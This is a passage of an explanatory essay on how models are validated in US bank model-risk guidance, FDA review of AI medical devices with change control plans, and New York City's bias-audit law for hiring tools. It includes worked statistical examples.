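The legal status of the old text, SR 11-7, was less clear than its title suggested. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. Banks had good reason to treat the text as more than advice, although the finding did not turn every "should" into a legal duty.

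### Putting a credit model on the inventory

Both texts divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and neither prescribes a list of tests.

Suppose a bank wants to replace an old scorecard for personal loans with a model that estimates an applicant's chance of default within 12 months. The new model combines several hundred decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The developers trained it on loans made from 2021 to 2023.

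The bank first enters the model in its inventory, the central record of models in use or under development. In 2011 the agencies said this record should include each model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, responsible staff, and dates of completed and planned validations. The 2026 text calls only for enough information to understand the risks. The longer list is still useful because, if a credit bureau sends faulty data, a bank that has recorded each model's inputs can look up every model that uses the bureau's file.

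The bank then decides how material the model is. Under the 2026 guidance, materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the model) with purpose. Most banks will rank a model used to decide $2 billion of lending a year among their most material. For a model that sorts marketing letters, the bank may simply record it and monitor its performance.

### Conceptual soundness

A validator checks whether the model's design and data make sense, starting with the developers' documents. Some serious errors can be found without running the model. For example, if the inputs include the number of calls from the collections department, the model relies on information that won't exist when someone applies for a loan, so it will perform very well in development but fail in use. The validator should also check which years the data covers, because borrowers in 2021 may still have had savings from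 pandemic relief payments.

Next, the validator builds a challenger, a simpler model trained on the same data. A logistic regression with a dozen inputs is a common choice because its weights are easy to read. To compare the two models, the validator can pair past borrowers who defaulted with past borrowers who repaid, and count how often each model gives the defaulter the higher risk. Suppose the new model gets 79% of pairs right and the challenger 77%. The bank has to decide whether two more correct pairs in a hundred justify a model that is harder to explain and maintain. The validator should also be suspicious of a much larger gap, since it may come from an input like the collections calls.

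Interpretability checks help the validator find out what the model relies on. One method shuffles a single input, such as income, among applicants and measures how much worse the predictions become. Another changes one applicant's income in steps and plots the estimated risk. If the risk rises with income over part of the range, the developers should explain why or constrain the model.

These methods can mislead when inputs are correlated. Shuffling income without changing loan size creates applicants who earn $20,000 and borrow $90,000, and the training data may contain nobody like them. The validator can check the result by retraining the model without income. Accurate explanations also help lenders comply with federal law, which requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons.

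The validator also tests the model by varying its inputs. In 2011 the agencies recommended small changes to see whether outputs stay within an expected range, changes to several inputs at once to expose interactions, and extreme values to find where the model stops working. For the loan model, the validator might raise income by 1% in 10,000 past applications and count how many decisions change. Models made of decision trees can change their estimates sharply at a threshold, and brokers will eventually discover where it is. For example, an applicant's estimated risk might fall from 9% to 5% when income goes from $49,900 to $50,100.

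Neither text calls for adversarial testing. A validator who changes inputs systematically will find some of the weaknesses an opponent could use, but the validator isn't trying to get a bad loan approved. A bank that wants to know how its model performs against coached applicants has to add that test itself.

### Outcomes analysis

The validator next compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing, but those loans come from the same years and the same economy as the training loans. An out-of-time test uses loans from a later period. Here the validator scores loans made in 2024, whose 12-month outcomes were all known by the end of 2025.

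Ranking and accuracy need separate tests. A model that predicts exactly half the true risk for every borrower still ranks them perfectly, so it passes the pair test. But a bank that relies on it will charge too little interest and set aside too little for losses.

Back-testing catches this error by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If the model gave each of 2,000 loans a 3% chance of default, it predicts 60 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6, and the number of defaults should fall between 45 and 75 roughly 95% of the time. If 84 borrowers default, the number is well outside that range, so the validator looks for a cause.

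The range of 45 to 75 assumes that borrowers default independently. A recession or a factory closure makes many of them default together, so the realistic range is wider. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to distinguish between model errors caused by a missing factor, a wrongly specified relationship and chance. A single bad year may not provide enough information to tell these causes apart.

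Back-testing is also slow, because a 12-month forecast takes at least 12 months to check. In the meantime, a bank can use early warnings, such as the share of borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. The 2011 text recommended using such measures alongside back-testing. It also recommended running an adjusted model in parallel with the original and comparing both with real outcomes. The agencies dropped both passages in 2026, as Orrick notes. Banks can still follow both practices, and a validator would be unwise to stop.

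### Monitoring and the population stability index

After release, the applicants may change even if the model does not. A bank that starts advertising on a student website will soon have younger customers with shorter credit histories. The population stability index is a common way to detect such drift. It compares the share of applicants now in each score band with the share expected from the development data:

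PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the expected share in a band, *a* is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bands. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total.

| Score band | Expected share *e* | Actual share *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
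| High | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | | 0.081 |

Validators commonly treat an index value below 0.1 as stable, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 as a reason to look more closely, and anything higher as a major shift. On that scale, a value of 0.08 needs no action. These cut-offs are industry convention and no rule sets them. Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance mentions the index.

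Fixed cut-offs also do not adjust for sample size. If nothing has changed and the development sample is large, the index will average roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of recent applications. With ten bands and 100 applications, the average is 0.09, so a small lender will often exceed 0.1 by chance. With three bands and 1,000 applications, the average is only 0.002, so a value of 0.08 would be clear evidence of a real shift, even though it counts as stable under the usual rule.

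The index also cannot show whether applicants have become riskier or safer, because swapping the expected and actual shares in the table gives the same 0.08. It compares only the mix of scores, so it may not change if unemployment doubles and people with the same scores default twice as often. If a band is empty, the index cannot be calculated, because the logarithm is undefined. The validator therefore has to look at the individual bands and inputs, and keep comparing predictions with defaults.

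Banks can also check a model by studying the cases in which loan officers override it. In 2011 the agencies asked banks to record the reasons for overrides and track the results. If officers approve 300 applicants whom the model rejected, and these borrowers repay about as well as everyone else, the officers probably have information that the model lacks. The agencies also left override analysis out of the new text.

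### Vendor models

Many banks, especially smaller ones, buy models whose code and training data the seller keeps secret. The agencies expect banks to validate these models too. In 2011 they advised banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's development, test results and limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they cannot inspect the code. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, and calls it sound practice to develop an understanding of the model.

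Suppose the bank buys its loan model from a vendor. The validator can send the vendor 5,000 of the bank's old applications and compare the returned scores with the challenger model's scores and with the borrowers' actual repayment. This tests the model on the bank's own customers without relying on the vendor's claims. A model that works well across the country may do poorly for a bank whose borrowers are mostly farmers with one large payment a year.

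The validator can also keep 500 of those applications as a reference set and resubmit them every month. A change in their scores shows that the vendor has changed something. The contract should require the vendor to give notice of such changes because US bank supervisors, unlike the FDA with some planned changes to medical devices, do not approve updates to an ordinary credit-scoring model in advance. The 2011 text also called for a contingency plan in case the vendor closes or withdraws the model. For a lender, this could mean keeping the old scorecard usable.

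### Effective challenge

These tests are of little use if the bank can ignore the results. Both texts use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective people who can get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The new version refers to expertise, sufficient independence and standing in the organisation, and no longer mentions pay in this context.

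Suppose the validator finds that the loan model predicts a 4% default rate among self-employed borrowers when the true rate is 7%. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with such a significant deficiency, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the problem is solved. The bank might send self-employed applicants to a human underwriter while the developers correct the model. Risk control staff should have authority to impose such limits, and any exception should have a deadline. In the 2026 text, validation clarifies "whether corrective actions may be warranted", which leaves more room for argument.

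The 2011 text suggests judging a validator's influence by looking for actual cases in which validation led to a change in a model or its use. Internal auditors can collect these cases, since their job under both texts is to judge whether the process works without repeating the validation. An auditor who finds 200 reports and no changed models has reason to suspect that the validators have little influence, since it is unlikely that all 200 models were perfect.

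### Language models outside the guidance

The 2026 guidance covers the tree-based loan model but not a language model that reads payslips and reports the applicant's income, even if that income figure feeds directly into the loan model. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance.

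Commentators disagree about how to read the exclusion. The first American Banker article supports removing a framework that did not fit language models, but objects to leaving nothing in its place. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another American Banker opinion article, argues that the agencies may have judged the technology too fast-moving for a fixed framework. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, advises US banks to stop citing SR 11-7 as the reason for validating generative AI, and points them instead to consumer-protection law, third-party risk and their boards' existing commitments.

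In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk and banks' use of AI. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC had already issued one on AI, including machine learning, in 2021. The new request had not appeared by 9 July 2026, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, from the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described it as planned.

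In February 2026 the US Treasury released a voluntary AI risk framework for financial services. It adapts NIST's framework to the sector through 230 control objectives, and each firm selects from them according to how far it has adopted AI. The objectives give validators a more detailed checklist than NIST's 72 subcategories, but the bank still chooses its own tests and pass marks.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, vendor risk and independent challenge. The OCC suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure and by how much they can do without a person, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The rule-based agent would not count as a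 model under the April guidance.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that the OCC's framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. The OCC still considers some principles of model risk management useful for generative AI. It suggests adapting the frequency and independence of checks to systems whose answers vary or that a vendor updates continuously. Monitoring may need to cover rare, harmful failures as well as average performance.

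Little is public about how individual banks test these systems. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, April 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose models. Such models are hard to validate because validation tests whether a model is fit for its intended use, and a general chatbot has no single use. A practical answer is to validate each use separately.

For the payslip reader, the validator could collect 600 payslips, have two people record the correct income from each, and compare the model's answers with theirs. If the model makes 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 3.5%. The size of the errors also matters, because reading $4,500 a month as $45,000 will do more harm than missing a few cents. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr, as quoted by FINOS, wants decisions made with generative AI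 to be well controlled, precise, "explainable, and replicable". Running each payslip through the model five times tests replicability by showing whether the answer varies.

The validator cannot review how the supplier trained the model, so the review of conceptual soundness is limited to the design around it, such as whether the model has access to the whole payslip and whether a person checks unusual values. Outcomes analysis is easier than for loans, because the correct income is on the payslip and nobody has to wait a year for the outcome. For monitoring, staff can check 50 live cases a week and rerun the original 600 cases whenever the supplier changes the model.

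Agents make validation harder because one system's output often becomes another's input, according to the first American Banker article. If three agents in a chain each handle 98% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the chain handles about 94% correctly. Each agent could pass validation while the chain fails the bank's standard, so the bank also has to test the full chain.

In the United Kingdom and Canada, ordinary model rules can cover such systems. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and a named senior manager is accountable for the programme. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can qualify. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on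 1 May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks and includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition. A bank's payslip reader could therefore count as a model in both countries but fall outside the US model guidance.

### Lighter guidance and the validator's leverage

Supporters of the new text have a good argument that it reduces wasted effort. According to Orrick, industry feedback and comments from the OCC indicated that supervisors and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended. For example, a bank with ten validators who each need six weeks per model can complete about 80 validations in a 48-week working year. If it had 400 models and validated them all annually, it would have to hire 40 more validators or accept shallow work. Ranking models by materiality would let the same ten people spend longer on the loan model and postpone validating the one used for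 marketing letters.

The second American Banker article contrasts the old concern about bad models with a new recognition that not using models is also risky. A bank that waits nine months to approve a better credit model lends with a worse one in the meantime. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

The worry is that a validator who objects to a profitable model now has a weaker argument inside the bank. Under the old text, the validator could warn the business manager that an examiner might criticise the bank for going ahead. The manager can now answer that examiners will not criticise the bank for failing to comply with the guidance. The validator can still cite the footnote on unsafe or unsound practices, but it is harder to show that one weak validation is an unsafe practice.

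That argument became even harder to make in August, when the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices of problems that a bank must fix. The new standards will direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A missing validation is a process failure until the loans go bad, which may take years. The new guidance omits the agencies' 2011 warning that validation is an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

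Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to scrap these limits on supervisory criticism. She warned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Examiners are still asking banks about AI. They had begun to raise it in routine examinations by June, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already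 have some of the tools they need. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with those efforts. A bank that has skipped validation will find examiners' questions uncomfortable, even if they cannot cite the April guidance against it.

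The lighter text is less than eight months old, so nobody can yet say whether it will lead to worse models, and neither the old guidance nor the new cites a measurement of how much validation reduces losses. Dropping the annual calendar is nevertheless easier to justify than softening the language on independence. The 2011 text already allowed developers to do validation work under independent review, and it made actions and outcomes the test of independence, with separate reporting lines as one way to support it. The new wording therefore gives banks little useful flexibility, and it removes a clear sentence that validators could cite.

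A bank can restore most of that leverage through its own policy. The board can let the head of validation block a material model, require a named executive to sign any decision to overrule the block, and ask for a yearly count of models changed, restricted or rejected. Executives who often overrule their validators would at least have to explain this to the board.

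## Validation of medical devices whose models change

A US bank can use a new credit model without its supervisor's approval, but a company usually needs FDA authorisation before selling a medical device with a learned model. The company's evidence describes one version of the model. If the company later retrains the model on data from new patients, the result is a version that the FDA has not reviewed.

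Suppose a company makes software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company can bring it to market by three main routes. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, and the De Novo route is for new kinds of device that carry less risk and have no equivalent on the market. The 510(k) route requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have taken the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The 510(k) route does not require prospective testing on people, in which a study enrols patients first and then observes the results.

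### What the FDA asks to see

In its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices, the FDA described the evidence it wants. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the coming 12 months. An earlier FDA agenda had put it on the lower-priority B-list. Companies can already use the draft to anticipate a reviewer's questions.

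In its statement of intended use, the company describes who will use the device, where, at what point in a patient's care and with how much automation. Software that only reorders a queue needs different evidence from software that tells an emergency doctor to send someone home. Even a very accurate detector may bring no benefit if radiologists ignore its flags. According to the FDA, the main evidence for devices that help doctors interpret images is typically a reader study, in which doctors read scans with and without the software.

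Developers should have no access to the test images, which should generally come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. One reason to use other hospitals is that models learn shortcuts. If a clinic photographs melanomas with a ruler in the picture and harmless moles without one, a model can learn to recognise the ruler. The model will then do well on test images from the same clinic, because the ruler appears with the melanomas there too.

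The company may remove blurred scans from its training data, but it should process the test data only in ways that match real use, since a hospital's scans will sometimes be blurred.

Testing the software requires a reference standard, which is a decision about which scans really show bleeding. If specialists make that decision, the FDA asks for their qualifications, what information they had, how they settled disagreements and how much their answers varied. Specialists who see the software's answer first may be inclined to agree with it, which would make the software look more accurate than it is.

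The company reports results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. A subgroup needs a statistically adequate sample only if the company makes a specific claim about it. For other subgroups, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients, so the evidence can be weak. For example, if the detector finds 18 of 20 bleeds in patients over 85, the 95% interval for its sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) is 70% to 97%.

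The company should state on the label that the device uses AI, what inputs it needs, what data it was trained and tested on, how well it performed overall and in subgroups, and what its known limits are. A children's hospital could then learn before buying the device that the company had tested it only on adults.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a well-known example of why testing at a new site matters. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, included the model in its system without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues, tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital.

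Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis case higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

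Epic and the Michigan researchers identified sepsis cases differently, which may explain some of the gap. This explanation would not help a hospital much, because its doctors need a model that predicts sepsis as they diagnose it. The study covers one hospital system and an early version of the model, so it cannot show how the model performed elsewhere. But it shows that a developer's figures can be a poor guide to how a model will perform at a hospital that adopts it.

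### How many cases a threshold requires

Suppose the company decides that the bleed detector passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is above 0.85. It tests the detector on scans with 100 true bleeds, and the detector finds 90. The Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of true cases and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94, so the detector fails. If it finds 360 of 400, the observed sensitivity is the same but the interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.93, and the detector passes.

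The company can find the passing score more quickly by calculating 0.85 + 1.96√(0.85 × 0.15/*n*), because the lower end of the Wilson interval exceeds 0.85 exactly when the observed share exceeds this value. Before the study, the company can also use this value to calculate how likely a good detector is to pass. The last column below gives that probability for a detector whose true sensitivity is 90%.

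| True cases in the test | Cases it must find | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 32% |
| 200 | 180 | 56% |
| 400 | 354 | 86% |
| 600 | 528 | 95% |

A good detector will fail a test on 100 cases about two times in three. The company may then be tempted to lower the threshold, so the FDA asks for success criteria and a justified sample size in the study plan. The plan also has to name the type of interval, because different methods can give different answers near the threshold.

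A detector that passes by finding 360 of 400 true cases can still perform poorly at one hospital. Suppose each of four hospitals contributes 100 true cases and the detector finds 97, 95, 93 and 75 of them. At the fourth hospital it misses one bleed in four, and the interval there runs from about 0.66 to 0.82, entirely below the threshold. The company needs a separate minimum for each site so that good results at three hospitals can't offset a poor result at the fourth.

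### The predetermined change control plan

Changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally require a new submission to the FDA. A company that retrains its device's model every year could therefore face a new review each time. Congress created an alternative in December 2022. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the company may make the planned changes without a further submission.

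FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include in such a plan. The current edition, from August 2025, calls for the same three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

**Description of modifications.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. "Retrain on new scans to reduce false alarms" could qualify, but "improve the model" is too vague. Other suitable changes include supporting another make of scanner or improving performance for a group of patients already covered by the intended use. The company also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be installed automatically or manually, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for models that update automatically, and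 suggests that companies limit how far such models can change.

**Modification protocol.** This part covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for each change. For the bleed detector, the main entries might look like this:

| What the company fixes in advance | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain once a year to reduce false alarms, with the same version for every hospital |
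| Data sources | Training scans from six hospitals; test scans from four others, with 100 true cases from each |
| Reference standard | Majority decision of three specialists who cannot see the software's answer |
| Metrics | Sensitivity, and the share of scans without bleeding that the software flags |
| Acceptance thresholds | Lower end of the interval for sensitivity above 0.85; at least 80 of 100 cases found at every site; significantly fewer false alarms than the original version |
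| Rollback | Return to the previous version if the software misses 12 or more of 60 bleeds in a monthly check |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a model with both the previous version and the original. If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses can accumulate. For example, if each update is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates can lose ten points and still pass every comparison.

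If a new version misses its thresholds, the company has to record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. It should not keep retraining until a version passes. A detector with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the 400-case test by luck. If the company tests ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 20%. The FDA therefore asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. It also asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

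Engineers also need to calculate how often the rollback rule would trigger. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the detector would miss an average of 6 of 60 bleeds a month, and it would miss 12 or more, enough to trigger a rollback, in about 1.5% of months. If its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss that many in about 85% of months. The rule therefore causes few false alarms and will usually catch a large drop within a month or two, but a fall to 87% could go unnoticed for much longer. The FDA lists rollback criteria among the points to consider but sets no numbers. The previous version also has to remain ready to install.

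An **impact assessment** here is an analysis of the benefits and risks of the planned changes, which is much narrower than an ethics review. The company compares the original device with a version that includes each change. It describes the risks of harm and unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol control them. It also considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect.

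Suppose the company plans both to reduce false alarms and to support a scanner that produces noisier images. Each change may be safe alone, but with both, a detector that flags fewer scans may miss small bleeds in noisy images. Reducing false alarms could also make the detector miss more bleeds in older patients, whose slow bleeds can look fainter on a scan. The company would have to test the changes together and report sensitivity by age.

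### Changes outside the plan

An authorised plan covers only the changes it describes, and only if the company follows the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains a patient monitor and notices that the new version can predict a crisis before it begins. The company cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no tests for prediction. In another, a company retrains ventilator software, a change listed in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It also needs a new submission.

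The plan is therefore more binding than the bank's validation policy or the retailer's release gate, since an executive can sign an exception to either of those. A significant departure from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction, so a careful company will choose a reference standard and data sources that it can still obtain in three years.

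The plan also affects later devices. A competitor that uses the bleed detector as its predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, which doesn't include any changes made under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later submission, that version can also serve as a predicate.

### How companies tested the devices on the market

Public evidence on cleared devices is much thinner than the draft guidance suggests. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites an evaluation that found publicly reported clinical performance studies for only about half of AI-enabled devices. According to the paper, those studies often contained too little information to judge whether the results would hold elsewhere. A company may have given the FDA more evidence than it published, but a hospital choosing a device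 can use only the published evidence.

Evidence of benefit to patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, also from 2026, states its main finding in its title. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of those devices, or 78%. The other 1,354 may still have been tested for accuracy, since a detector can have good evidence of accuracy without a study of whether patients live longer. But the reason to buy the bleed detector is that faster reading should help patients, and accuracy alone does not establish that.

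*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covers 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years. That figure probably understates how long problems take to appear, because the newest devices have not been on the market long enough for a late recall.

Companies had reported clinical performance studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, or 30%. Only 4 of the 13 gave details of the study design, 1 gave results by sex and 2 gave results by age. If recalled devices had reported studies as often as AI-enabled devices in general, about 21 of the 43 would have had one, and 13 or fewer would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This does not prove that better studies prevent recalls, because companies recall devices for many reasons, including software faults that a clinical study might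 never reveal, and devices with and without reported studies may differ in age and type.

### Cost, delay and the case for more evidence

Developers reasonably complain about how much work validation takes. If 5% of head scans show bleeding, the company needs about 8,000 consecutive scans to find 400 true cases. Three specialists who each spend two minutes on every scan would need 800 hours between them. The company can reduce the work by selecting scans with known bleeds, but it may collect mostly obvious ones and overestimate sensitivity.

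Delaying a good device can also harm the patients it would have helped. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay access, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. The Chamber represents device manufacturers and model developers, who would pay for additional tests, but it also represents healthcare systems. It accepts that rules could be either too strict or too lax.

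*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that a 510(k) device may be equivalent to a predicate that itself lacks rigorous clinical validation, so a chain of products can rest on little testing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* proposes that if devices from faster routes prove more prone to problems, wide adoption of new devices should wait for robust evidence, with controlled introduction and closer monitoring until then.

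A limited introduction is a sensible way to address both concerns for a device like the bleed detector. A few hospitals could start using it early while the company collects the cases it needs, and patients elsewhere would not depend on an untested version. A change control plan also reduces delay, but only for changes the company can foresee. It moves much of the work to the start, when a small company may have the least money and know least about what it will want to change.

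Testing a model at several outside sites makes less sense when only the hospital that built it will use it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

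Generative AI makes it harder to choose a metric in advance. A model that drafts a radiology report can omit a bleed, invent one or give the wrong location for one, so sensitivity measures only part of its performance. The FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI devices in an August discussion paper that covers testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be.

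A hospital can check a device itself without waiting for new rules. It can run the bleed detector on its own past scans, without showing the results to doctors, and compare the flags with the final diagnoses. With 100 past bleeds, it would have a good chance of noticing a drop to 75%, like the one at the fourth hospital, before any patient depended on the software.

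## New York City's bias audit for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the results of bias audits of their hiring software, whereas hospitals often cannot see the test results a device company gave the FDA. The law does not require any particular audit result. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, reports that no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

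### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or other AI methods to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or promotion. It covers this software only when employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

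Suppose a delivery company in Brooklyn uses software to choose which applicants for driving jobs to interview. The law applies even if a manager decides whom to hire, because screening counts as an employment decision. It would not apply if the company used the software only to find people who had not yet applied.

The company may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the company or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the company remains responsible for it.

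The company then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the company must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the company does not have to offer one. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

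### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the delivery company's software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 18 of 100 women (18%), the impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30, or 0.60. The ratio for men is 1.00 because they have the highest selection rate.

The law sets no pass mark, so under this law the delivery company can publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the software. The city's guidance for employers, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a poor result does not oblige an employer to do anything, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The 0.8 figure often cited in discussions of these audits comes from the four-fifths rule in federal employment guidance.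 Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. It is a rule of thumb and cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

An impact ratio also has sampling error. With these numbers of applicants, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.96. The gap between men and women is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the company cannot tell whether the long-run ratio is below 0.8. The city's rules do not require auditors to report an interval.

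For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the company interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. The rules set only a minimum, so an auditor may add this calculation, but an employer who wants a favorable result has no reason to ask for it.

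### How the choice of data changes the ratio

The company's engineers normally have to supply historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. They may limit these records to a certain period or region, but the summary should then explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the law as a case study and notes that the law leaves many such details to the auditor, including how to interpret the evidence.

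The delivery company's 300 applications could produce very different results, depending on which ones the audit includes:

| Applications in the audit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring only | 40 of 100 | 8 of 50 | 0.40 |
| Autumn only | 20 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Spring and autumn | 60 of 200 | 18 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both seasons, plus a second employer | 120 of 300 | 198 of 400 | 1.00 |

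The company may have a good reason to use only the autumn data. For example, if the vendor replaced the model in August, the spring results describe software the company no longer uses. But a company could also write an explanation when it chose the autumn data only because it preferred the result, and a reader of the summary would struggle to distinguish the two cases.

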